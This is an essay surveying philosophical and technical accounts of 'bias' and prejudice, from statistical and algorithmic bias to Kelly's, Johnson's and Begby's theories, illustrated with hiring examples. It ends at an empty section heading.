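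Jarrahi and colleagues used a computer to sort 6,520 articles on AI and bias into 18 topics according to the words in their abstracts, and found that "bias" had no single meaning. In work on magnetic resonance imaging, it refers to a smooth distortion of the image. In work on neural networks, it refers to an adjustable constant in a neuron. They conclude that the field needs a more cohesive understanding of bias. However, some of this variety may only reflect unrelated uses of the same word, since adjusting a constant in a neuron doesn't express a view about discrimination.

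### Social bias in computing

When people worry about biased hiring software, they usually mean social bias. The classic account is Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which calls a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. A program that rejects people at random is not biased in this sense because it is not systematic, and one that systematically rejects people who can't do the job need not be unfair.

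Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguish three sources of bias. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, as when a firm trains a program on the decisions of managers who preferred men. Technical bias comes from technical constraints. For example, a program might list applicants alphabetically, and recruiters might read only the first screen. Emergent bias appears when people use a system, as when a firm applies a program designed for Canadian résumés to Indian ones.

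Later writers disagree about whether a biased system must be unfair. Ghosh and Wilson argue that bias is only a tendency in one direction and that researchers should reserve "harm" for its bad effects. They imagine a model that offers flu vaccinations to older adults before younger ones. Someone could call this age bias, but it may be the fairest policy, because older people are at greater risk. If the policy is fair, it is not biased under the 1996 definition.

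In *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), the sociologist Mike Zajko says writers on AI use "bias" both for what is inaccurate and for what is undesirable. A hiring program that misses the best-qualified person because of an irrelevant factor is biased in the first sense, and better data might fix it. But a program can also reproduce an unequal society accurately. An image search for a job that men dominate may return mostly photographs of men, which some people call gender bias although the results match the facts. Zajko thinks the word is poorly suited to such cases because it helps designers identify what to remove but not decide what kind of society they should want.

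A more recent definition is meant to allow for legitimate differences between groups. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) considers a ranking that correlates with gender only because gender correlates with education, which may be relevant to the task. He calls a ranking biased if it consistently places members of a protected group below other people with the same task-relevant features. This makes bias easier to test for, but someone first has to decide which features are relevant.

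### Two attempts at order

Traag and Waltman propose a single definition of bias as an unjustified direct causal effect. They draw causes as arrows between variables. If an employer turns people down because of their race, an arrow runs from race to hiring, and if that effect is unjustified, it is a racial bias in hiring. They call an effect a "disparity" if any arrow in its causal chain is a bias.

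Traag and Waltman illustrate the difference between bias and disparity with Griggs v. Duke Power Co., an American case in which the court found that the company's business needs did not justify requiring a high-school diploma. The requirement disadvantaged applicants of some races because race affected their chances of having a diploma. On their definition, the company's hiring had a diploma bias, which produced a racial disparity, but no racial bias. If the job had needed a diploma, the effect of having one on hiring would have been justified. Hiring would still have had a racial disparity if race had an unjustified effect on who finished school, but the place to correct it would have been the schools.

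The definition separates bias from error, because a decision can be accurate even if something unjustified influenced it. It also applies to more than the familiar groups. If a firm divides its applicants between a harsh recruiter and a generous one, the choice of recruiter has a direct and unjustified effect on their scores, so the firm has a recruiter bias.

The definition does not settle which effects are justified, and Traag and Waltman accept that data cannot show this. They also admit that several diagrams can fit the same observations, so two researchers may disagree about which effects are direct. Adding a variable can change which effects count as direct. If race affects a recruiter's impression and the impression affects hiring, the racial bias is in the impression and hiring has only a racial disparity. Some scholars doubt that race or gender can be a cause, because nobody can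 change a person's race and leave everything else the same. Traag and Waltman reply that people can still ask what would have happened if a White person had been Black, though they agree that it is hard to say what else about the person should change. Statistical bias falls outside the definition unless it reflects an unjustified direct effect, and so does inductive bias.

The other proposal, in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), is to use "bias" for the fact that a system's data or estimates systematically deviate from their intended target, and "fairness" for the moral question of how the system treats people. Some biases are unfair in themselves, some cause unfairness, some are harmless, and designers may introduce others to correct an unfairness. This distinction suits the shrunken interview scores well, because an employer can say that they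 are biased, which is a matter of arithmetic, and then ask whether they are fair to candidates with short records.

Separating a technical "bias" from a moral "fairness" departs from ordinary speech, in which "biased" is already an accusation. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that their "fairness" covers roughly what Friedman and Nissenbaum meant by "bias", so a reader of both works has to translate between their terms. The technical word also still depends partly on moral judgement, because Ekstrand and colleagues treat societal bias as a deviation between the actual world and one without illegitimate discrimination, and nobody can measure that without deciding which discrimination is illegitimate.

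Lindloff and Siegert also separate bias from unfairness, but they argue that the opposite of fairness is discrimination, meaning distinctions drawn on irrelevant grounds. On their view, it is fair to judge a candidate by her qualifications but not by her gender. They call fair differences in treatment "good" bias, so the word keeps both its positive and negative uses.

| Meaning of "bias" | Standard departed from | Are groups involved? | Is it a criticism? | Hiring example |
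|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday partiality | Impartiality | Often | Usually | A manager favours a friend's daughter. |
| Statistical bias | The true value | Only if someone sorts the errors by group | No | A firm shrinks interview scores towards the average. |
| Cognitive bias | Probability theory or rational choice | No | Yes, of reasoning | A recruiter forgets how few applicants are suitable. |
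| Response bias | A neutral cutoff | Not necessarily | No | A strict recruiter rejects most borderline candidates. |
| Implicit bias | Equal treatment | Usually | Yes | A recruiter who denies any preference keeps choosing men. |
| Inductive bias | Openness to every possible rule | No | No | A program prefers rules that use a single fact. |
| Bias term in a neural network | A constant of zero | No | No | An engineer raises the constant, and the program invites more applicants. |
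| Social bias in computing | Fair treatment, on Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition | Usually | Yes | A program learns from managers who preferred men. |
| Unjustified direct causal effect (Traag and Waltman) | A moral view of which causes should count | Not necessarily | Yes | An employer requires a diploma that the job doesn't need. |
| Systematic deviation from a target (Ekstrand and colleagues) | The intended target | Not necessarily | No, since "unfair" does that work | A test underestimates everyone by five points. |

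## Do the different meanings share a common core?

Philosophers have recently proposed two answers. Thomas Kelly thinks that a bias is a systematic departure from some standard, which fits the use of the word as a criticism, as when someone calls a manager biased. Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson think that a bias is whatever settles a conclusion that the evidence leaves open, which fits the neutral use in machine learning, where a program with no bias could learn nothing.

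### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. This excludes random errors and departures from mere conventions, so a recruiter who ignores a pointless office custom isn't biased. The norms may be moral, such as treating people with respect, or concern belief, such as following the evidence.

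Kelly also distinguishes two senses of the word, as the book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. In the pejorative sense, calling someone biased is a criticism. For example, a judge who favours one race departs from the norm of impartiality. In the non-pejorative sense, the word is only a description, as when a biased coin departs from the standard set by a fair coin, which lands heads half the time.

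Which norm applies can depend on a person's role. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a woman at a swimming pool who deliberates impartially even though she has a special obligation to one of the children. Most people would think her callous, but not a lifeguard who did the same. Similarly, a member of a hiring panel owes the applicants impartiality, while a friend who coaches one of them for the interview does not.

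The account also explains why people arguing about bias keep accusing each other of it. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly discusses the familiar retort "you only think that I'm biased because you're biased!" If two panel members disagree about whether an employment gap should count against an applicant, each thinks the other is departing from the right norm, so each can sincerely accuse the other of bias.

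### Bias as what fills the gap in the evidence

*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) describes Mary, an applicant whom three graduate programmes in mathematics reject. At the first, Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract, logical thinking. At the second, Ms. O professes egalitarian principles, but Mary just seems less suitable to her, for reasons that she doesn't spell out and that wouldn't hold up if questioned. The third uses MatGPT, a program trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers in mathematics, most of them men.

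Only Mr. T has a belief he could report if asked. Ms. O may have an unconscious association between women and weakness in mathematics, and MatGPT may simply measure how closely Mary resembles past successes. But all three start from the fact that Mary is a woman and conclude that she is unsuitable. Her sex doesn't settle whether she is good at mathematics, so something else must lead them to that conclusion, and Johnson calls it a bias, whatever form it takes.

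She and Antony call the gap between evidence and conclusion "underdetermination", because a limited body of evidence always fits more than one conclusion. For example, a picture of a shaded disc reaches the eye as a flat pattern that a bump, a hollow or a patch of ink could produce. If the disc is lighter at the top, most people see a bump, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The assumption creates an illusion on the page, but it usually works outdoors, where the sun is overhead. Johnson points out that a deep-sea creature living where light comes from below would need the opposite assumption.

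On this functional account, which defines a bias by what it does, biases are assumptions that don't come from the evidence and that reduce the possible conclusions to a manageable number. The hiring program needed a bias to choose among the eight rules that fitted its records equally well. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, finds an early version of the idea in David Hume, who argued that people can't learn from experience that the future will resemble the past, because learning anything from experience already requires assuming it. She argues that people would know less if they relied on sensory evidence alone.

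A bias may be good or bad. Antony's example is a bent coin, which a magician can use to delight an audience and a cheat can use to win bets. She argues that social prejudice comes from applying useful habits of mind in the wrong surroundings. People readily agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction do. They agree because they think of ticks as sharing a nature and because the disease is dangerous. This habit is usually harmless, but when people apply it to an unfamiliar ethnic or religious group, they may treat the conduct of a few members as a trait of the whole group.

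Antony is less forgiving of biases that come from wanting a conclusion to be true, because the facts don't correct them. She therefore thinks tobacco companies should not fund research into the effects of smoking. Kelly gives a related example in an excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Plato suggested that true courage is most likely to be found among philosophers. Although he offers an argument, readers suspect him of bias because this is just what a philosopher would say.

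Johnson also imagines a fourth evaluator, Dr. R, who looks only at Mary's standardised test scores, avoids any information about her sex, and rejects her because the scores are low. Johnson suggests that this could still be gender bias if women score lower because they have less access to test preparation. The scores would then stand in for sex, and the evaluation would resemble one that drew conclusions from Mary's sex. Traag and Waltman, who define bias as an unjustified direct effect, would call the result a gender disparity and look for the bias in whatever limited women's access to preparation.

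### Referees, long division and misleading evidence

Kelly discusses a basketball referee who can't apply the rule about collisions. If a defender steps sideways into the path of a player with the ball, the defender commits a foul called blocking. Kelly's referee sometimes calls blocking and sometimes calls charging, a foul by the player with the ball. His errors are random, so he is incompetent but not biased. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a referee who calls charging every time, against both teams equally often. This referee departs from the rules systematically, so Kelly's account implies that he is biased, but intuitively he just makes a lot of mistakes.

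Kelly could reply that this referee is biased against players with the ball, and that we miss it because we sort fouls by team. But that reply doesn't work for a pupil who always leaves out the zero in long division, and so works out 612 ÷ 6 as 12 instead of 102. He is making a systematic error, but he isn't biased against anyone. Johnson gives the similar example of always pronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle".

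The functional account handles these cases better. The digits determine the answer to a division, and once the referee has seen the defender step sideways, the rules determine whose foul it was, so neither case requires a bias to reach an answer. The referee would have a bias in Johnson's sense if he had a poor view of the collision and assumed that the player with the ball was at fault.

Beliefs that fit misleading evidence are harder to classify. People once had good reason to believe that the sun goes round the earth. The reviewer thinks they obviously weren't biased, and objects that Kelly's account counts them as biased because they departed from the truth. Kelly seems willing to accept such results. In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he argues that people can be biased because of their social environment even if their own thinking is faultless, and that sometimes the only way to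 avoid bias is to be irrational.

Suppose a firm's old appraisals underrate members of group B, and a new recruiter has no reason to distrust them. If she relies on them, she will underrate group B too, but if she ignores them, she will disregard what looks like good evidence. Kelly holds that the recruiter can be biased precisely because she reasons well. The reviewer holds that truth is only the goal of belief, while the norm people must follow is to fit their beliefs to the evidence, which the recruiter does by relying on the appraisals. I would call the appraisals biased, and perhaps her estimates, but not the recruiter.

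On the functional account, everyone who learns from experience relies on a bias, including a careful recruiter. This avoids blaming her, but it also means the word "bias" no longer distinguishes her from a prejudiced recruiter. Johnson accepts that the account needs a further theory of which biases are bad.

### Kelly's reply

Kelly acknowledges that long division and mispronunciation look like counterexamples, but replies that he is offering an explication of bias, not an analysis. An analysis would give conditions that match every correct use of the word. An explication, a notion he borrows from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, replaces a messy concept with a clearer and more useful one, and may depart from ordinary usage "at the margins". Johnson treats both accounts as explications, so a few odd results don't refute either.

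The reviewer answers that Kelly's departures from ordinary usage are not marginal. Suppose a recruiter often reasons that because good engineers finish a certain course, an applicant who finished it must be a good engineer. This is bad logic, since poor engineers may finish the course too, but a habit of bad logic isn't what people mean by bias. *AI biases as asymmetries* raises a similar objection to Danks and London's definition of bias as deviation from a standard, which would make any crime a bias. Kelly's word "systematic" would exclude a single theft but not repeated burglary.

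*AI biases as asymmetries* proposes asymmetry as the common core instead. Kelly also gives symmetry a large role. He thinks many biases involve failing to treat like cases alike in some relevant respect, as when a university treats equally qualified applicants differently because of their race. This explains why the consistent referee and the pupil don't seem biased. The referee treats both teams alike, and the pupil makes the same mistake in every sum.

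Johnson thinks Kelly's account and the functional account overlap. She uses Kelly's example of Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. A donkey that always chose the left bale would systematically treat like cases differently, as Kelly's account suggests, and would also settle a choice that the evidence left open, as the functional account requires.

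Symmetry is probably the best candidate for a common core, but it is of little use until someone decides which cases are alike. The referee treats the two teams alike but not the two players in a collision. The harsh recruiter treats all candidates alike, but the scores are still statistically biased. People can also be treated equally badly. The reviewer mentions an American football player who said his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated everyone the same, like dogs.

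### The 2025 symposium

In 2025, the journal *Philosophical Studies* published a symposium on Kelly's book, with comments by Selim Berker, Gabbrielle Johnson and Daniel Greco.

Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly uses that sense to defend his account against counterexamples and to argue that people can know the external world is real while being biased against sceptical alternatives. Berker argues that the distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative senses fails in both places. If he is right, Kelly can't answer the long-division case by saying that the pupil's errors are biased only in the way a coin can be. The reviewer raised a similar difficulty about logical mistakes, which people do criticise.

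Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), offers a view of what non-pejorative biases are and resists Berker's suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word "bias" is a misuse. Statistical usage seems to support Kelly here, since statisticians call estimates biased without criticising them. Berker's suggestion is more plausible for everyday speech, where the word usually implies some criticism.

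In reply to Johnson's *Bias, Norm, and Function*, Kelly argues that many paradigmatic cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. Consider a manager who knows that a candidate from group B is better than one from group A, but hires the one from A because he dislikes B. His evidence has settled who is better, so his dislike isn't making up for missing evidence, yet this is a clear case of bias. If the candidates were equally good, Johnson could compare the manager to the donkey. She might also say that knowing who is better doesn't settle whom to hire. But then almost any decision would be underdetermined, even when the evidence was complete.

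Greco's *Introspecting bias* concerns Kelly's claim that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to discover one's own biases. Kelly says even God could not have made people who reliably detect their own biases this way. On the norm-theoretic account, a recruiter who wonders whether she is biased will check her judgements against norms she already accepts, and will probably find that they comply. When she checks other people's judgements against the same norms, she will find more departures. Kelly uses this to explain the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to see less bias in themselves than in others.

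This reasoning doesn't rule out introspection altogether. A recruiter might notice that she is warming to a candidate because of his accent and know that she shouldn't. In his replies, Kelly grants that the credibility of his claims depends partly on further empirical research, and clarifies his view of introspection to show it is consistent with the possibilities Greco raises.

### Where each account draws the line

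For Kelly, prejudice and misjudgement can depart from different norms. A prejudiced assessor disregards the evidence or fails to respect people, while a mistaken one fails to reach the truth. If accuracy is a genuine norm, a habit of misjudging in one direction is a bias, but a single misjudgement isn't. On the functional account, a bias is part of how someone reaches a judgement, and a misjudgement is a judgement that turns out to be wrong. Good and bad judgements both involve biases, and a prejudice is a bad kind of bias.

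| What the assessor does | Misjudgement? | Biased on Kelly's account? | Biased on the functional account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the scoring guide and takes ten points off everyone | Yes | Yes, if accuracy is a genuine norm | No, because the guide settles the score |
| Makes random errors | Yes | No | No, because the errors follow no pattern |
| Marks women down because of a stereotype | Often | Yes | Yes |
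| Relies in good faith on distorted appraisals | Yes | Yes, if accuracy is a genuine norm | Yes, but this is not a criticism |
| Knowingly rejects the better candidate out of dislike | No | Yes | Doubtful, because the evidence leaves nothing open |

Supporters of the functional account still have to say what makes a bias bad. Antony has argued that this depends on how likely the bias is to lead to the truth. In *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (2024), Johnson calls this a good start but incomplete, because it also matters how the bias works. Her example is the assumption that men are dangerous. One person may have absorbed a statistical pattern that links men with danger, while another believes that men share an inner nature that makes them dangerous. Both conclude that a particular man is dangerous, but the first person's bias is warranted only if the pattern holds, and the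 second's only if men have such a nature.

This could also happen in hiring. If women in some region have had fewer chances to train as engineers, an assessor who has noticed this and one who believes women are naturally worse at engineering might give the same women the same low scores. An employer who saw only the scores could not tell the assessors apart, but the second assessor's scores, even when accurate on average, rest on a false belief about women.

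### Is "biased" already a moral accusation?

Antony and Johnson hold that calling a judgement biased does not in itself criticise it. Kelly holds that using the word pejoratively implies that a norm is genuine and that somebody has departed from it, and other people may dispute either claim. Such disputes matter more when the accusation is meant to change what companies or governments do. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, argue that in such cases people should call an algorithm biased only if nobody could reasonably reject the moral claim behind the accusation.

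They imagine a bank whose algorithm gives fewer loans to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears when researchers control for income, assets, education and credit history, but members of the minority do worse on these measures because of discrimination in education, housing and work. Some people would say that the algorithm is not biased, because it predicts repayment accurately. Others would call it biased, even if they agreed about every prediction, because it increases an unjust inequality.

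Muralidharan and colleagues call an algorithm biased in a descriptive sense if its predictions are more accurate for some groups than for others. It is biased in the normative sense if that difference in accuracy also makes it wrong, in at least one respect, to use the algorithm on everyone without distinction. They don't think writers can avoid the moral question by sticking to the descriptive sense. Readers would still take the word as a criticism, and if it did lose its negative force, the social norm against discrimination might weaken.

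They treat an accusation of bias as a moral demand, because it implies that someone ought to fix the algorithm, stop using it or compensate people. They argue that it is authoritarian to press such a demand through law, official guidelines or activism if others can reasonably disagree with it. They count a disagreement as reasonable only if it survives flawless reasoning between people who have equally good evidence and adequate moral motives. Their objection does not apply to philosophical discussion, or to a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use.

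In a medical example of the test, trained graders detect 90 per cent of serious cases of diabetic eye disease, while an algorithm detects 97 per cent in one ethnic group and 100 per cent in everyone else. Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, would find something wrong with the algorithm. Sufficientarians, who think what matters is that everyone has enough, might not, because the less favoured group still does better than it did with the graders. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that if the sufficientarian view is reasonable, public bodies should not call the algorithm biased.

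If the algorithm detected only 89 per cent of cases in that group, the group would receive less than the existing standard of care. Egalitarians and sufficientarians would both object. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that libertarians would too, because patients can legitimately expect the standard of care and a doctor who gave them less would be deceiving them. It would then be acceptable to publicly call the algorithm biased.

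Muralidharan and colleagues argue that libertarians can support accusations of bias, even though libertarianism restricts the use of state force mainly to preventing violence, theft and fraud. This restriction might seem to make almost every such accusation unacceptable, because an employer whose program rejects Black applicants but accepts White ones with similar qualifications need not use force or deceive anyone. On their view, libertarians can regard this discrimination as wrong without wanting the law to punish it, and can therefore support an accusation of bias as informal social pressure. They think a version of libertarianism is unreasonable if it implies that such discrimination isn't wrong.

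Muralidharan and colleagues also deny that an algorithm is biased whenever it contributes to an unjust inequality. They propose that it is biased if nobody could reasonably deny that people who use it do wrong by creating or deepening such an inequality. Taylor Swift may have benefited from prejudices about race and looks, and her ticket sales may widen unjust inequalities, but that doesn't mean she does wrong by selling tickets. The bank's critics therefore have to show that its use of accurate predictions is itself wrong, not only that the inequality behind them is unjust.

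Their argument explains why a dispute about the bank's algorithm can continue after everyone accepts its error rates. But the public-justification requirement is itself a contestable moral claim. It favours the least demanding of the reasonable views, so when people disagree about whether an inequality is unjust, the people it disadvantages have to wait for a consensus before a public body may call it biased. Someone could reasonably object to that too, so if a regulator imposed the requirement on the people who write its guidelines, the requirement might not meet its own standard.

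## Can a prejudiced judgement be accurate, and is it still wrong?

A prejudiced recruiter can be right by luck, but a recruiter who relies on a true generalisation is a harder case. Suppose a firm once gave every applicant a trial and learned that 60 per cent of applicants from group A could do the job, compared with 40 per cent from group B. Ruth, from group B, now applies. The firm has a one-hour work sample, which nine in ten able applicants pass and nine in ten of the others fail. The recruiter skips it and rejects Ruth because of the figure for her group. Suppose Ruth could not have done the job, so his judgement was accurate. Whether he was prejudiced depends on what a prejudice is, and whether he wronged her is a separate question.

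### Must a prejudice be false or unreasonable?

Vinten (2025), in *On Prejudice*, defends what he calls the standard account, which he finds in the psychologist Gordon Allport and the philosopher Miranda Fricker. The central idea in Allport's *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) is that prejudice means thinking ill of others without sufficient warrant. Allport didn't count most Americans' hostility to Nazi leaders during the Second World War as prejudice, because there was abundant evidence for it. Nor did he consider people prejudiced if they corrected a hasty judgement once they learned more. For Fricker, a prejudice is a judgement made or maintained without proper regard to the evidence. On both definitions a prejudice has to be unreasonable, but it can be true, since a careless reasoner sometimes reaches the right conclusion.

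Fricker illustrates this with Solomon, a character invented by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming village and believes that women are not half as competent as men at abstract thinking. He has never met a woman who pursued it, and the men around him agree. Fricker thinks his belief at this point is an honest mistake. Then he goes to university and studies alongside women who are good at abstract thinking. If he still doesn't change his mind, she calls him prejudiced.

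Begby, in *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, replies that Solomon might reasonably keep his belief. Few people who hold a stereotype think it true of every member of a group. They treat it more like "ducks lay eggs", which people accept although male ducks lay none. If Solomon thinks women are less able on average, he will expect a few very able women to exist and to meet them at a university.

The reply works only up to a point. Suppose Solomon thinks that men average 100 on some measure of abstract thinking and women 90, that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15, and that the university takes everyone above 115. About 16 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women would then qualify, so he should expect about three men for every woman. Meeting brilliant women is consistent with his belief, but meeting as many women as men should make him doubt it. Begby would say that Solomon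 could respond by believing in a smaller gap, which would still be a prejudice. Solomon could also suspect the university of favouring women, and Begby stresses that old beliefs reasonably affect how people interpret new evidence.

In this paper, Begby defines a prejudice by its content, as a negative and false stereotype about a group. McKenna explains in a review of Begby's 2021 book, *Prejudice*, that Begby there considers prejudices usually or even always false but allows that people can be justified in believing them. Some people learn a prejudice together with a warning that outsiders will deny it, so later denials carry little weight with them. Begby thinks we can't morally blame such people for the harm their justified beliefs cause, though we can still hold them liable for it. An employer who grew up like Solomon might therefore owe something to a woman he turned down, without deserving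 blame.

Vinten reports several objections. M. Giulia Napolitano distinguishes "sea turtles are long-lived", which is true because of what sea turtles are like even though many die young, from "American barns are red", which only reports what is common. She thinks prejudices resemble the claim about turtles. If so, both able women and the fact that universities long excluded women count against Solomon's belief, since the exclusion explains why he had met no female scholars. Napolitano concedes that this doesn't prove that prejudice is never rational. Kelly objects that on Begby's later definition, a person who believes on solid evidence that men are more violent than women is prejudiced, while one who ignores the evidence because it is unwelcome is not. That seems the wrong way round. Begby does show that a reasonable person can hold a harmful false stereotype, but calling every such belief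 a prejudice makes it harder to distinguish Solomon in his village from someone who refuses to learn.

In *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, the Cambridge philosopher Jessie Munton argues that prejudice can consist entirely in which information comes most readily to mind. On this view, a person is prejudiced against a group when their information is unduly organised around that group, even if all of it is accurate and well founded. For example, a manager might know the records of 40 employees but think of the same two failures from group B whenever someone from that group applies, although equally many people from group A failed. Munton regards this as a fault in how the manager handles information, even though everything she remembers is true. Munton (2025) develops the view at book length in *Priority and Prejudice*. It covers cases that a definition in terms of belief would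 miss, but it depends heavily on the word "unduly", since someone who checks a firm's hiring for discrimination also thinks about groups all day and need not be prejudiced.

| Account | Must a prejudice be false? | Must it be unreasonable? | Must it be unfair? | Is Ruth's recruiter prejudiced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allport | No | Yes | No, an unwarranted ill opinion is enough | Not about the group, but perhaps about Ruth |
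| Fricker | No | Yes | No, since a reviewer can be prejudiced against a research method | Yes, if skipping the work sample shows disregard for evidence |
| Begby | Yes in his paper, usually in his book | No | It can wrong people whether or not it is reasonable | No in his paper, since the figure is true, but possibly in his book |
| Munton | No | Yes, in how the person organises information | No, it need not affect behaviour | Yes, if Ruth's group unduly crowds out other facts about her |

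### A true average and a poor estimate

Fricker thinks people may rely on stereotypes that are generally reliable. In her example, a customer distrusts an honest used-car salesman because most used-car salesmen are dishonest. Begby doubts that many people have checked whether they are. Fricker thinks the customer has misjudged the salesman through bad luck, without prejudice. Ruth's recruiter could defend his use of the figure in the same way, but not his decision to skip the work sample. If he accepts everyone from group A and rejects everyone from group B, he will be right 60 per cent of the time in each group, whereas with the work sample he would be right 90 per cent of the time.

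An accurate figure can also be a bad guide to the next case. In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton separates the accuracy of a statistic from its projectability, meaning whether people can legitimately extend it to new cases. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives the example of a woman who asks a friend whether to have her Dalmatian spayed. The friend finds that almost all Dalmatians are infertile and advises her not to bother, but they are infertile because their owners have them spayed. Similarly, suppose applicants from group B did badly in the firm's trials because supervisors gave them the oldest machines, which the firm has since replaced. The 40 per cent figure would still be accurate, but it would be a poor forecast for Ruth. The distinction doesn't help when the figure does extend to her, the case that worries Tamar Gendler.

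### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, starts from a CIA handbook that warns analysts against errors in estimating probabilities, including neglect of base rates. She argues that people who live in a society structured by race, and who disapprove of that, face a similar problem. If they don't take in how traits and jobs are distributed among racial groups, they lack relevant information. If they do, the information will prompt associations that they have to spend mental effort controlling (passage reproduced in idiolect's *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, 2014). Either option puts the thinker at a disadvantage. But she also draws a "sad conclusion", quoted in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, that such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". Most of her critics have addressed this conflict between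 accuracy and fairness.

Her main example comes from the memoirs of the historian John Hope Franklin. The night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where few members were black but almost all the attendants were. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. He told her that she could give the check to a uniformed attendant, and that all the attendants were in uniform.

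Franklin's answer weakens the example, because his suit was better evidence than his race of whether he worked there. Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, notes that the woman ignored the suit. Basu (2020), in *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, avoids this problem by describing a club where male guests and male staff all wear tuxedos, so clothing doesn't distinguish them.

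Ruth's case is closer to Franklin's than to Basu's, because better evidence was available within an hour. Of every 100 applicants like her, 36 of the 40 who could do the job would pass the work sample, and so would six of the 60 who couldn't. If she passed, the chance that she could do the job would be 36 in 42, or about 86 per cent. For an applicant from group A who passed, it would be about 93 per cent. If the groups were equally large, a recruiter who ignored them would put both chances at 90 per cent. Ignoring the base rates would therefore make each estimate three or four percentage points less accurate, but wouldn't change the decision of a firm that hires anyone more likely than not to succeed. Passing a second, independent work sample would bring both chances above 98 per cent.

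Gendler is still right that ignoring group membership loses some accuracy. If more people pass than the firm has places for, it would do slightly better by preferring those from group A. Economists have a formula for how much weight to give a group average alongside individual evidence, and the weight is seldom zero.

Other philosophers dispute that we must choose between accuracy and fairness. Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, argues that avoiding automatic stereotyping is often best for both, even when the stereotype reflects social reality. The work sample fits her argument, since a recruiter already sure about group B is less likely to use it. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people can know a statistic without its coming to mind, and can arrange their surroundings so that it doesn't. The Brains Blog's *Stereotyping,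 Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* says that forgetting stereotypes altogether would be a mistake, because someone ignorant of them couldn't recognise when others were being stereotyped.

Basu mentions Jennifer Saul's political worry that the dilemma makes opponents of racism look irrational. This is a reason to hope that Gendler is wrong, but not evidence that she is. Basu also discusses a more useful argument from Mark Nelson, that evidence never obliges anyone to form a belief, since otherwise people would have to believe infinitely many trivial things that follow from what they know. The recruiter could therefore, without being irrational, form no belief about whether Ruth can do the job. But he still has to decide what to do about her application, and Nelson's argument doesn't settle that.

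### Do moral stakes raise the evidence a belief needs?

Basu thinks there is no conflict. She defends moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. Suppose you ask your wife on a Friday whether the bank opens on Saturdays, and she thinks it does. If little depends on the answer, you can take her word. If a late deposit would mean overdraft fees, her word no longer seems enough, although the evidence is the same. Basu argues that the risk of wronging someone also raises the standard of evidence, just as a criminal court demands more proof than a civil one. On her view, the woman at the club needed more evidence than Franklin's race to be justified in believing he was an attendant.

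Sarah Moss, another defender of the view, concentrates on statistical evidence. Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* adapts one of Moss's cases, in which a consultant visits a firm where almost all the women are administrative assistants, sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is an assistant. On an approach that Gardiner attributes to Moss and Bolinger, the possibility that she isn't an assistant is morally important enough that he has to rule it out, and the statistic can't do that. By the same reasoning, the recruiter can't dismiss the possibility that Ruth is able.

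Bolinger's version is the most exact. It concerns acceptance, which means taking something for granted and no longer looking for evidence about it. The test for whether someone may accept a claim is to rank the available actions by their expected value on the present evidence, then again as if the claim were certain. If the best action changes, the evidence isn't good enough, though stronger kinds of evidence, such as a reliable witness, can justify acceptance in another way. Suppose hiring an able person gains 10 points, hiring anyone else loses 10, and using the work sample loses 1.

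| Action | Expected value on the evidence | Value if Ruth certainly can't do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Reject her now | 0 | 0 |
| Give her the work sample and hire her if she passes | +2 | −2 |
| Hire her without it | −2 | −10 |

On the evidence, the recruiter should give Ruth the work sample, but if she certainly couldn't do the job, he should reject her. So he shouldn't accept that she can't do it, and doing so is a mistake even if only the firm's interests count. If using the work sample lost the firm 4 points instead of 1, its expected value would fall to −1, and rejecting her at once would be best for the firm both on the evidence and if she certainly couldn't do the job. Fairness could then change the decision. There is a 40 per cent chance that she is able, so if turning away an able applicant because of her group is a wrong worth more than 2.5 points, the expected loss from rejecting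 her exceeds 1 point, and the recruiter should still use the work sample. Bolinger counts such wrongs whether or not the decision maker cares about them.

She argues that their size depends on what other people do. If three employers use the same figure, an able applicant from group B has no chance with any of them. If they use independent work samples, all three will reject her only once in 1,000 times. Bolinger makes a similar point about a person injured by an unidentified bus in a town where one company runs 90 per cent of the buses. A court that decided such cases by market share would blame that company every time, whereas witnesses' mistakes wouldn't all fall on one party. Being taken for a waiter is a small matter unless it happens everywhere and limits a person's opportunities.

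On her account, an accurate judgement can also wrong someone, because accepting a claim on inadequate evidence exposes them to an unjustified risk even if the claim turns out to be true. Ruth can therefore complain that, to save an hour, the recruiter took a 40 per cent risk of wrongly rejecting her.

### Is the fault in the belief, the act or the attitude?

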